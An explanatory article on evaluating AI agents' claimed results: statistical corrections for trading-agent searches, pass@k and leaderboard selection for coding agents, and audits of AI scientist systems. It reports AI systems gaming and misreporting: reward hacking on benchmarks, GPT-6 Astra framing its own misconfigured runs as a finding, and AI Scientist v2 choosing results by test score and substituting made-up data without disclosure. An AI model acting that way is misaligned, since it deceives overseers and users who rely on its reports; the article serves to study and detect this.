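In the example with four strategies, suppose the benchmark is cash that earns nothing and each block is one quarter. Drawing four quarters with repeats gives 256 possible artificial years. Strategy A reaches its real total of +8% in 60 of them, so someone who knew only about A would calculate a p-value of 23%. At least one of the four strategies reaches +8% in 152 of the 256, so the p-value that accounts for all four is 59%.

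Every strategy goes through the same artificial days, so near-copies get similar results and barely affect the best result. The developer therefore doesn't have to estimate how many of her trials are independent, which was a difficulty with the deflated Sharpe ratio.

White applied the test to 3,654 models for predicting the daily direction of the S&P 500, using data from June 1991 to May 1994. The best model was right on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when considered alone and 0.204 after accounting for the search across all the models. A Bonferroni correction would have left no evidence that it beat the benchmark.

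The test also suits an agent that keeps searching. The software only has to store the best result so far for each artificial history, and it can update the p-value after every trial, but it must include every trial. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes tests of this kind for assuming a known number of trials, which the search process in modern machine learning often obscures.

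### Hansen's refinement

Very poor strategies can make the Reality Check too strict. Suppose a good strategy beat the benchmark by 10%, with a standard error of 4%, which by itself gives a p-value of 0.6%. The developer also tried a heavily leveraged strategy that trailed the benchmark by 80%, with a standard error of 30%. The Reality Check treats this second strategy as if it were as good as the benchmark. Because the second strategy's returns are erratic, it beats the benchmark by at least 10% in about 37% of artificial histories, which raises the good strategy's p-value to about 37%.

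Hansen identified two causes and proposed remedies for both in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* (2003). Measuring each strategy's result in standard errors would reduce the p-value in this example to about 1.2%. Using the data to recognise that the leveraged strategy is clearly worse than the benchmark would bring it back to about 0.6%. This version, the test for superior predictive ability, is the better choice when an agent's log contains many obvious failures.

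### A held-out period works once

A simpler approach is to withhold part of the data from the agent until the search is finished, then test one chosen strategy on it. This works even if nobody knows how many strategies the agent tried, because the search could not have used the withheld data.

A developer whose strategy fails on the held-out period may be tempted to test her second choice on the same period. If she does, she has started choosing strategies by their held-out results. Revising a prompt after seeing the held-out score has a similar effect. So does letting the agent keep notes on the score, because its next proposal can then depend on the held-out period.

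Bailey and colleagues also object that developers usually know how the market did in the held-out years, and may unintentionally design strategies to suit them. They add that the test needs a lot of data, and cite a rule against holding out part of a record with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.

Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes software that lets a search use its final period of data only once, after discovery and validation stages. The software writes a permanent receipt before opening the final period, which counts as used even if the program then crashes. In one search, a language model proposed a rule for selling same-day insurance against falls in a Nasdaq-100 index fund. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in discovery, 3.34 in validation and 0.26 in the final period. The rule still made money in the final period, but its profit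 per trade had fallen by about 90%, and the software rejected it.

The final period lasted only six months, so if these ratios are annual, the standard error is about 1.4, and the result is compatible with a true ratio of 2. Zhang was right not to promote the rule, but the test does not show that it was worthless. He cannot settle the question by testing the rule on the same six months again.

A validation stage is useful even when the final test period remains unused. Zhang tested 232 simple daily rules, and four passed discovery. All four used the same signal, but some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. Opposite rules can both pass if the market was rising anyway. Three of the four rules went on to validation, and all three failed.

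### An agent's hundred strategies

Gencay's August 2026 study combined the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting and a held-out period to test an AI agent that designs trading strategies. The agent built each strategy from a menu of checked tools, such as a stock's return over the past year or a rule for ranking stocks, and could not write code. None of the tools used future data. The software logged every strategy the agent tested.

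In the main search, the model gpt-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks, of which 99 were valid. The agent could see results only for the design period, 2017 to 2021. The simulation deducted commissions, spreads and other costs. The table compares the agent's best strategy with portfolios that involved no search.

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Return, 2022–2025 |
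|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best strategy | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| Buy and hold, equal weights | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | +51.5% |
| Random weights | 0.06 | −0.09 | −1.0% |

The winner was a contrarian strategy that used recent price moves and trading volume. Across the 102 logged trials, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone was 1.21. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the usual standard of 0.95. In the held-out years, the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14. That interval excludes the design-period ratio of 1.69, which was therefore almost certainly inflated, but it is consistent with a modest edge.

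The deflated figure depends heavily on how many of the trials were independent. In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gencay found that 100 strategies from such a search amounted to only six to eight independent ones. If the main search was just as repetitive, and the spread of its Sharpe ratios stays the same, using seven trials instead of 102 lowers the threshold from 1.21 to about 0.66 and raises the deflated figure to about 99%. The strategy would then have passed the correction for luck and still collapsed in the held-out years, which is a good reason not to rely on the correction alone.

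### Why the overfitting probability was 0.01

The probability of backtest overfitting for this search was only 0.01 because most of the other candidates lost money. The winner kept beating them on data that had not been used to pick it, but it could do that without making much money itself. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the winner was sound.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 strategies trade so often that costs guarantee a loss, and the other ten break even on average. The strategy that performs best on either half of the data will almost certainly be one of those ten. On the other half, it will almost certainly beat the median strategy, which is one of the 90. The overfitting probability will therefore be close to zero, even though the winner's expected profit is zero.

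Hopeless candidates can therefore make a good strategy fail the Reality Check and a useless one pass the overfitting test. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding strategies that are bound to fail. When each attempt builds on the one before, they recommend including only the final version. An agent's log should still list every draft, but the overfitting calculation should leave out the abandoned ones.

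A clearer example is another of Gencay's searches, which had 21 trials and an overfitting probability of 0.11. Its chosen strategy had a Sharpe ratio of −0.80 in the design period and −0.75 in the held-out years. The ranking was fairly stable, but the strategy lost money in both periods. Anyone reporting the overfitting probability should also report how often the winner lost money in the test halves, which the same calculation provides.

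### Another model and five repeat searches

Gencay repeated the main search with claude-sonnet-5, which produced 80 valid strategies and explored 39 combinations of features, compared with 22 for gpt-4.1. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design period and −0.33 in the held-out years, when it lost 29%. The deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and the overfitting probability was 0.51.

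Five shorter searches with gpt-4.1, each with 18 trials, did better. All five winners came from the same family of strategies, which trade when prices move out of their usual range. They returned 26% to 33% in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, about the same as buying and holding. None passed the correction for luck, with deflated Sharpe ratios between 0.15 and 0.29.

All five searches produced a profitable strategy, but these repeats add little evidence that the strategy will keep making money, because three of the five winners were nearly identical and all five were tested on the same four years. The repeats do show that gpt-4.1 reliably arrives at this kind of strategy.

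### Nine years of funds

The tests would be useless if nothing could pass them, so Gencay ran another experiment with 39 funds covering shares, bonds, gold, currencies and bitcoin, and held out nine years of data instead of four.

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio, 2007–2016 | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2025 | 95% interval, 2017–2025 | Return, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 | +249% |
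| All 39 funds, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 | +108% |
| Trend-following | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 | +55% |
| Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 | +23% |
| Agent's best strategy | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 | −21% |

Only the two passive portfolios had intervals entirely above zero. The random portfolio made 23% and had a higher Sharpe ratio than trend-following, which has decades of research behind it. A profit in held-out years is therefore weak evidence by itself, even when the test lasts nine years.

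The overfitting probability for the agent's search was 0.80, which Gencay presents as a successful warning because he calculated it from the design period alone. But the probability was lower, at 0.01, 0.11 and 0.51, in the three other searches that also had poor held-out results, so a low value did not mean that a result would hold on unused data.

Gencay also took a set of weekly trading rules that he used himself and tested them on a gold fund. The rules counted as one trial because he had specified them before the test, though that count is generous if he had tuned them on some of the same years. They gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, when simply holding gold returned 257%. Pre-registration makes a good result more believable without making it more likely. Another signal that he specified in advance, tested across the 39 funds, also lost 13% in the held-out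 period.

### The planted look-ahead strategy

Gencay tested whether statistics would expose a data leak by planting a strategy that had access to the next day's return. The strategy got a perfect deflated score and passed the overfitting test, and its Sharpe ratio rose from 34.7 in the design period to 51.5 in the held-out years.

Held-out data did not help because it contained the leak too. A reader would be suspicious of a Sharpe ratio of 35 but could easily miss a smaller leak that produced a ratio of 2. Ruling out such a leak requires checking what the agent could see and when.

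| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | A winner no better than the luckiest of many useless trials | Look-ahead, unlogged trials |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | A winner whose rank doesn't last | Look-ahead, unlogged trials, a poor strategy among worse ones |
| Reality Check and Hansen's version | A winner that beats the benchmark only by luck | Look-ahead, unlogged trials |
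| Held-out period, used once | A result inflated by any search, logged or not | Look-ahead, a lucky or unlucky test period |

All four tests can also miss changes in the market after the data end. Wrong assumptions about trading costs also distort the returns used in every test.

### How far the study reaches

Gencay, the study's only author, built the system, chose the tests and traded the human strategy. He published the evaluation code and the search records, so others can check the calculations. Both models are older, and the agents in the main searches had only prices and trading volumes. A stronger model, or one with news and company accounts, might find something these agents could not.

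The list of stocks came from current index members and included only eight stocks that stopped trading during the test. Survivorship bias usually makes a strategy look better than it is, so the agent's poor results are more convincing. But it also makes the buy-and-hold portfolio in the comparison look better.

The biggest limit is that the held-out period for stocks is only four years. Over that period, a strategy needs a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1 for its confidence interval to exclude zero. The S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.67 in those years, so it would have failed too. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would pass only about 22% of the time. The failures show that the agent had not found anything outstanding, but they cannot distinguish a moderately good strategy from a useless one.

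The follow-up, by the same author, included many more searches. Gencay ran 53, each with up to 100 candidates, using two models. In 37 of them, the agent could report a strategy only if it beat the best result expected from luck, given the trials so far. The agent reported finding nothing in 36 of those. In all 16 searches without this rule, it reported a strategy. With or without the rule, the held-out results were too weak to rule out a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

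Using the threshold during the search also saved money. One version stopped once the threshold had stayed above the best result for several trials, and it reached the same outcome after eight or nine trials, about a twelfth of the usual number. But an agent could learn to lower the threshold by padding its log with mediocre strategies, as a dishonest developer might. After 50 trials, adding one strategy with an exactly average score lowers the threshold by about 0.7%. Gencay proposes either setting a minimum spread of scores before the search starts or never letting the threshold fall.

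## Judge a coding agent's record

A coding agent's record is easier to check than a trading agent's. Anyone with the agent and the task can repeat the run, and a test suite can often show within minutes whether the agent succeeded. But a developer can let an agent attempt the same bug ten times, publish a video of the attempt that worked, and truthfully say that the agent fixed the bug without help.

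### One attempt or ten

Benchmarks report success in three ways:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. The table shows both for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time.

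| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | Almost 0% |

A seller could advertise this agent as solving 97% of tasks, while a customer who needs it to work three times in a row would succeed 2.7% of the time.

Repeated attempts at one task are rarely independent, because some tasks are easy for an agent and it fails others every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each mixed task on each attempt, its pass@1 would be 50%, its pass@10 about 67% and its pass^3 about 38%. Putting the 50% average into the formulas for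 independent attempts would instead give a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. The evaluator therefore has to calculate each measure separately for each task and then average the results.

Chen and colleagues (2021) published the standard way to do that in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

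where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent makes six attempts and three succeed. There are 15 possible pairs of attempts, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/15, or 80%. Three pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/15, or 20%. The simple formulas would give 75% and 25%, because they allow the same attempt to count twice. The estimate is unbiased because every pair is equally likely to be the two attempts a user would have got. It needs at least k attempts, so someone who ran an agent three times cannot report its pass@10 without assuming independence.

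### When the best attempt is a fair result

A pass@k score is a fair headline figure when the claim is about the most a system can do, or when users will also pay for k attempts and can reliably recognise a good one. If a user can always tell whether an attempt succeeded, the 30% agent needs 3.3 attempts on average to produce a success, which may be good value at a dollar per attempt.

Software tests do not catch every problem with a patch. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source projects. They rejected them for poor code quality and for not following the projects' conventions. Maintainers also reject some patches written by people, so the test scores do not necessarily overstate the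 agents' ability by a factor of two.

Still, a rejection rate like that makes a high pass@10 less valuable. Suppose the 30% agent makes ten attempts at each bug and the user accepts the first patch that passes the tests. The user will get a passing patch 97% of the time, but an acceptable one only about 49% of the time. More attempts hardly help, because unacceptable patches can pass the tests too. The user could instead review each passing patch until one is acceptable. If every attempt has the same chance of success, this takes an average of 6.7 attempts and two careful reviews, and the reviewer's time probably costs more than the agent's.

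### The margin of error

A success rate from a few tasks is a rough estimate. The usual margin, two standard errors either way, works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval works better. For an observed rate p over n independent tasks, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Tasks solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
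|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

High reliability is especially hard to demonstrate. After n successes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. METR does not report results at that level, partly because it would need many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

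Repeating each task gives less information than the number of runs suggests. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks six times each, and the agent's results follow the GPT-5 pattern, with one third of tasks always solved, one third never solved and one third solved half the time. The correlation between two runs of the same task is then 2/3, so the 600 runs give only as much information as 600 / (1 + 5 × 2/3), or about 138, independent runs. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, but treating all 600 runs as independent would give 4.

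### What leaderboards leave out

The best-documented case of selection on a leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that the site let some companies test several variants of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The study also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. Companies can train on this data, and in one of the study's experiments, doing so improved a model's results on arena-style questions by up to 112%.

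The site's operators disputed some of the figures. They replied that any company could submit more models, that they had described private testing publicly since March 2024, and that it made no sense to show scores for models nobody could use. The last point is weaker than the others, because even if the losing variants stay unnamed, a reader needs to know how many there were to correct the winning score.

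Luck alone would not have helped Meta much. With 3,000 votes, an arena rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high. A 13-point lead means winning 52% of comparisons, and new votes after release would remove that error. If the variants really differed, the winner's advantage would last, but it might come from pleasing the arena's voters rather than from being more useful elsewhere. A rival that submitted only one model would have had less chance to learn what voters like.

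A developer can do the same with a coding benchmark by trying different harnesses. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good harnesses on a benchmark of 500 tasks, running each task once, and the results again follow the GPT-5 pattern. The best score will be about 2.4 points too high, or about 5.4 points too high if the benchmark has only 100 tasks.

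Published rankings often depend on gaps of that size. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, wrote that GPT-6 Astra "does win clearly" on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks. Astra scored 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. Astra's lead over Sol is large, but for its 2.1-point lead over Fable to reach two standard errors, each model would need about 4,300 independent attempts, or fewer if both attempted the same tasks.

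The same article describes a harness problem in ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between steps, and OpenAI's launch chart compared that score with those of older models run under less favourable conditions. The setup may accurately reflect how people use the product, as MindStudio says, but the chart does not show how much of the improvement came from the model.

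METR's procedure avoids much of this selection. Its staff choose and adjust the harness on a small set of development tasks, then measure the agent on a separate, larger set. They run each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and count every run unless something other than the agent went wrong.

That exception needs care, because METR says it often has to restart runs when its own systems break or a task needs fixing. If an evaluator wrongly blames its own systems for one in five failures and reruns those tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50% will score about 56%. The evaluator can prevent this by specifying in advance which errors justify a restart and publishing the number of restarts.

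Some successes also need to be removed, because an agent sometimes gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before changing any score.

### Pull requests and abandoned work

Public code repositories show what agents do for real users, rather than on benchmark tasks that somebody selected for testing. Most of that work arrives as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests made by five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, across 61,000 repositories. The agents worked faster than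 people, but maintainers accepted their requests less often than people's.

A dataset of pull requests leaves out work that users abandoned before opening one. How much it leaves out depends on the product. In 2025, Copilot's agent opened a draft pull request when it started a task, which made its failures public. Codex first showed its work to the user, who could discard it without opening a pull request.

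Suppose users give each of two agents 100 tasks. The first agent opens a pull request for every task, and maintainers merge 50. Users of the second discard 40 poor attempts in private and open 60 pull requests, of which maintainers merge 45. The second agent's merge rate is 75% and the first's is 50%, although the first completed more tasks. A company that runs both agents could compare them fairly by counting every assigned task, including those that never led to a pull request.

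Merge rates can mislead in other ways. Many repositories belong to one person, who may merge a change to a hobby project without reading it. A user may also repair an agent's code before the merge, and the agent still gets the credit. Other closures lower an agent's merge rate even though its work was good, because someone else has fixed the bug or the project no longer wants the feature. Comparing agents within the same repositories removes some of these differences but still leaves out the discarded work.

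### Developers who would not work without AI

Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and sceptics widely cited the result.

METR then began a larger experiment with newer tools and introduced the new data in its February progress report (METR, 2026). According to its update of 24 February, some developers were no longer willing to join. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

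Developers returning from the first study took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR warned that the speed-up could be much higher among the people and tasks missing from the study.

Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most lowers the estimated time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take four. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 65, a saving of 35%. If she keeps three of the quick tasks out of the study, the remaining seven go from 70 hours to 53, and the measured saving is 24%. Random assignment does not correct this, because she removes the tasks before they are assigned.

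METR later tried a design that did not require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants eight hours to make the same training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best, since there was only one task. But the pilot measures the gain from a newer model, so it cannot show how much faster either group worked than people without AI.

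### Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours

Companies often demonstrate their agents with one very large project. The AI company Anthropic did this twice in autumn 2026 with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Its agents translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, written with four colleagues, describes both projects:

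| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens (pieces of text the model wrote) | About 6 billion | A third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |
| Direction | A researcher, plus a platform built for formal proofs | No researcher steering the run |
| Failures | Early attempts lost track of the project | Over half of the 100-agent runs on a shared machine stopped or restarted |

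The second team started with 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones toward the theorem, along with the definitions they used and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. It also had 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September project had already proved. During the run, the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. Some of the reduction in time and tokens must have come from the material the team was given, so the comparison with September does not measure how much the model had improved.

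1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours amount to more than three years of continuous work by one agent. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens, two billion tokens would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the text the agents read.

These disclosures let a reader decide which claims the project supports. The computer check shows that the proof is valid. The failures in the 100-agent runs came from a lack of memory, disk space or processing power, so they are little evidence of the model's ability. They do matter to a customer who would have to pay for crashed runs when repeating the project. A reader would need the number of full-size attempts and several comparable projects to estimate how often a team of 1,000 agents would finish such a job. Martin reasonably describes this single success as a "toy experiment" that suggests what such teams can do.

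Shorter accounts omit much of this detail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says in its opening that the models formalised the proof in 30 hours. It lists this alongside software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, three working electronic devices and two solved problems in black hole physics. All of these came from testing before release, when staff presumably tried many ambitious projects. The list is good evidence that the models can sometimes do such things, but a customer planning a migration needs to know how many other migrations the testers attempted.

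### What coding agents can do now

Hidden failures make a record unreliable, but they do not show that the agent is weak. Evaluators who count failures still find that coding agents have become very capable. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

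The 27-hour figure is based on a 50% success rate. METR also publishes horizons at 80%, which are shorter. Anyone quoting the 27 hours should add that the agent is expected to fail half of the tasks of that length, and that the tasks are self-contained with clear success criteria. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Individual horizons are also imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. It adds that the topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. If an agent solves seven of 14 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 27% to 73%. METR narrows the uncertainty by fitting a curve through all its tasks, but the tasks near the horizon still strongly influence the estimate.

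Longer tasks made the problem worse at first. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

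Estimated time horizons also depend on the method of analysis. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

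One bias understates the agents' horizons. METR bases its human times only on successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is more certain than any model's exact horizon.

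METR also warns that its list of the most capable models is incomplete because it lacks the capacity to test them all. Its policy is to publish every estimate it trusts once the model is public. If it follows this policy, gaps in the list should not depend on how well a model did.

Results on ordinary office work are less impressive. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the output as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from the same two companies, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2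 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the standard.

Epoch's score has its own selection effect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a model scores 100% on one of six equally weighted tasks and averages 65% on the other five, dropping the mastered task lowers its score from 71% to 65%. If Epoch keeps retiring mastered tasks, the average score could stay flat while agents take over more of the work.

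In one of the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent that writes its own report can therefore mislead even if it includes every failed run. That is a good reason for a person to read some of the logs.

Companies' internal figures show how much a success rate depends on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A writer could use any of these figures as the headline. An agent can also improve without its success rate rising if staff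 respond by giving it harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks lines of code changed and experiments run, but those totals can grow even if much of the work is later thrown away.

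## Judge a research agent's record

A computer-checked proof is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it, but selection alone can produce an experimental result. An agent that tries 20 useless changes to a training method will probably find one that seems to help, and a reader who sees only that experiment will believe something false.

Even when a proof is valid, hiding the agent's failed attempts makes the agent look more reliable and cheaper to use than it is. It can also make the agent look more independent, because a person who reads 50 drafts and picks the correct one has done part of the work.

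A proof in ordinary mathematical prose falls between the two cases, since someone has to judge whether it is correct. If an agent writes hundreds of such proofs and keeps the ones that pass an imperfect check, some of the proofs it keeps will be convincing but wrong.

### How AI scientist systems choose their results

AI scientist systems are agents that carry out a research project from idea to finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of bad practice. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, in which the systems had to learn hidden rules about sequences of coloured shapes.

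The data came in the usual three parts: training data for fitting a method, validation data for comparing versions of it, and test data. A researcher should use the test data only once, like a held-out trading period. The most important experiment tested whether the systems choose results by their scores on the test data.

Both systems use a language model to choose which of their experiments to develop further or include in the paper. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each system, each with five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of every project with the test scores reversed, so that the best experiment on the training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiment in both versions. Each system chose ten times for each version of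 each project.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment in the original projects, but chose it 49% of the time when that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted the same way, but less. The 200 choices in each column come from only 20 projects, so they carry less information than 200 independent choices would, but chance cannot plausibly explain the AI Scientist v2's increase.

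But the reversed projects are artificial. A careful researcher who saw excellent validation scores next to a terrible test score might suspect a bug and hesitate too. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates results in ordinary papers.

How much a system overstates its accuracy by reporting only its best test score depends mainly on the size of the test set. Suppose it compares five equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the one that scores highest. With 10,000 test examples, as in these projects, the reported accuracy will be at most about half a percentage point too high on average. With 200 examples, it could be 3.3 points too high. If the system compares 100 methods on those 200 examples, the error could reach seven points, which is larger than many published improvements.

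### Three other tests

Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random to find out whether the systems trained on test data. A system that had not done so should then not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported a test accuracy of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper.

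In another test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, which the researchers had given random names to hide their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when the instructions included the best previous score on each dataset, and 18% when they didn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, which is a poor way to choose but favours the system only if the easy datasets are listed first.

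The researchers found no sign that either system picked whichever accuracy measure made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. The AI Scientist v2 used neither of the two requested measures in 16 of 40 runs. A reader who sees an unexpected measure in a paper might still suspect manipulation, so the log should include the reason for the choice.

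### Why the paper is not enough

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect these four problems. For each one, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem, so guessing would be right half the time. A language model judged every project twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
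|---|---|---|
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Misusing accuracy measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |

The paper describes the winning experiment, and the log lists the others with their scores, so an auditor can see what the system left out. The code shows which data the system loaded. The systems rarely trained on test data, so the researchers planted most of the examples themselves. Real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones.

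Even with the logs, the auditor is only good enough for a first screening. It caught 67% of the projects that chose results by test score and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. If 20 of 100 projects had this problem, it would flag about 13 of them and about 22 of the other 80, so a person would need to check each flagged project.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper by an AI scientist system. This would help only if the logs were complete. The study covers just two systems, and they used models that are now old. But any system has the same weakness if it shows test scores to the model that chooses its results. A developer can fix this by withholding the scores until the choice is final.

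### AI-written papers in peer review

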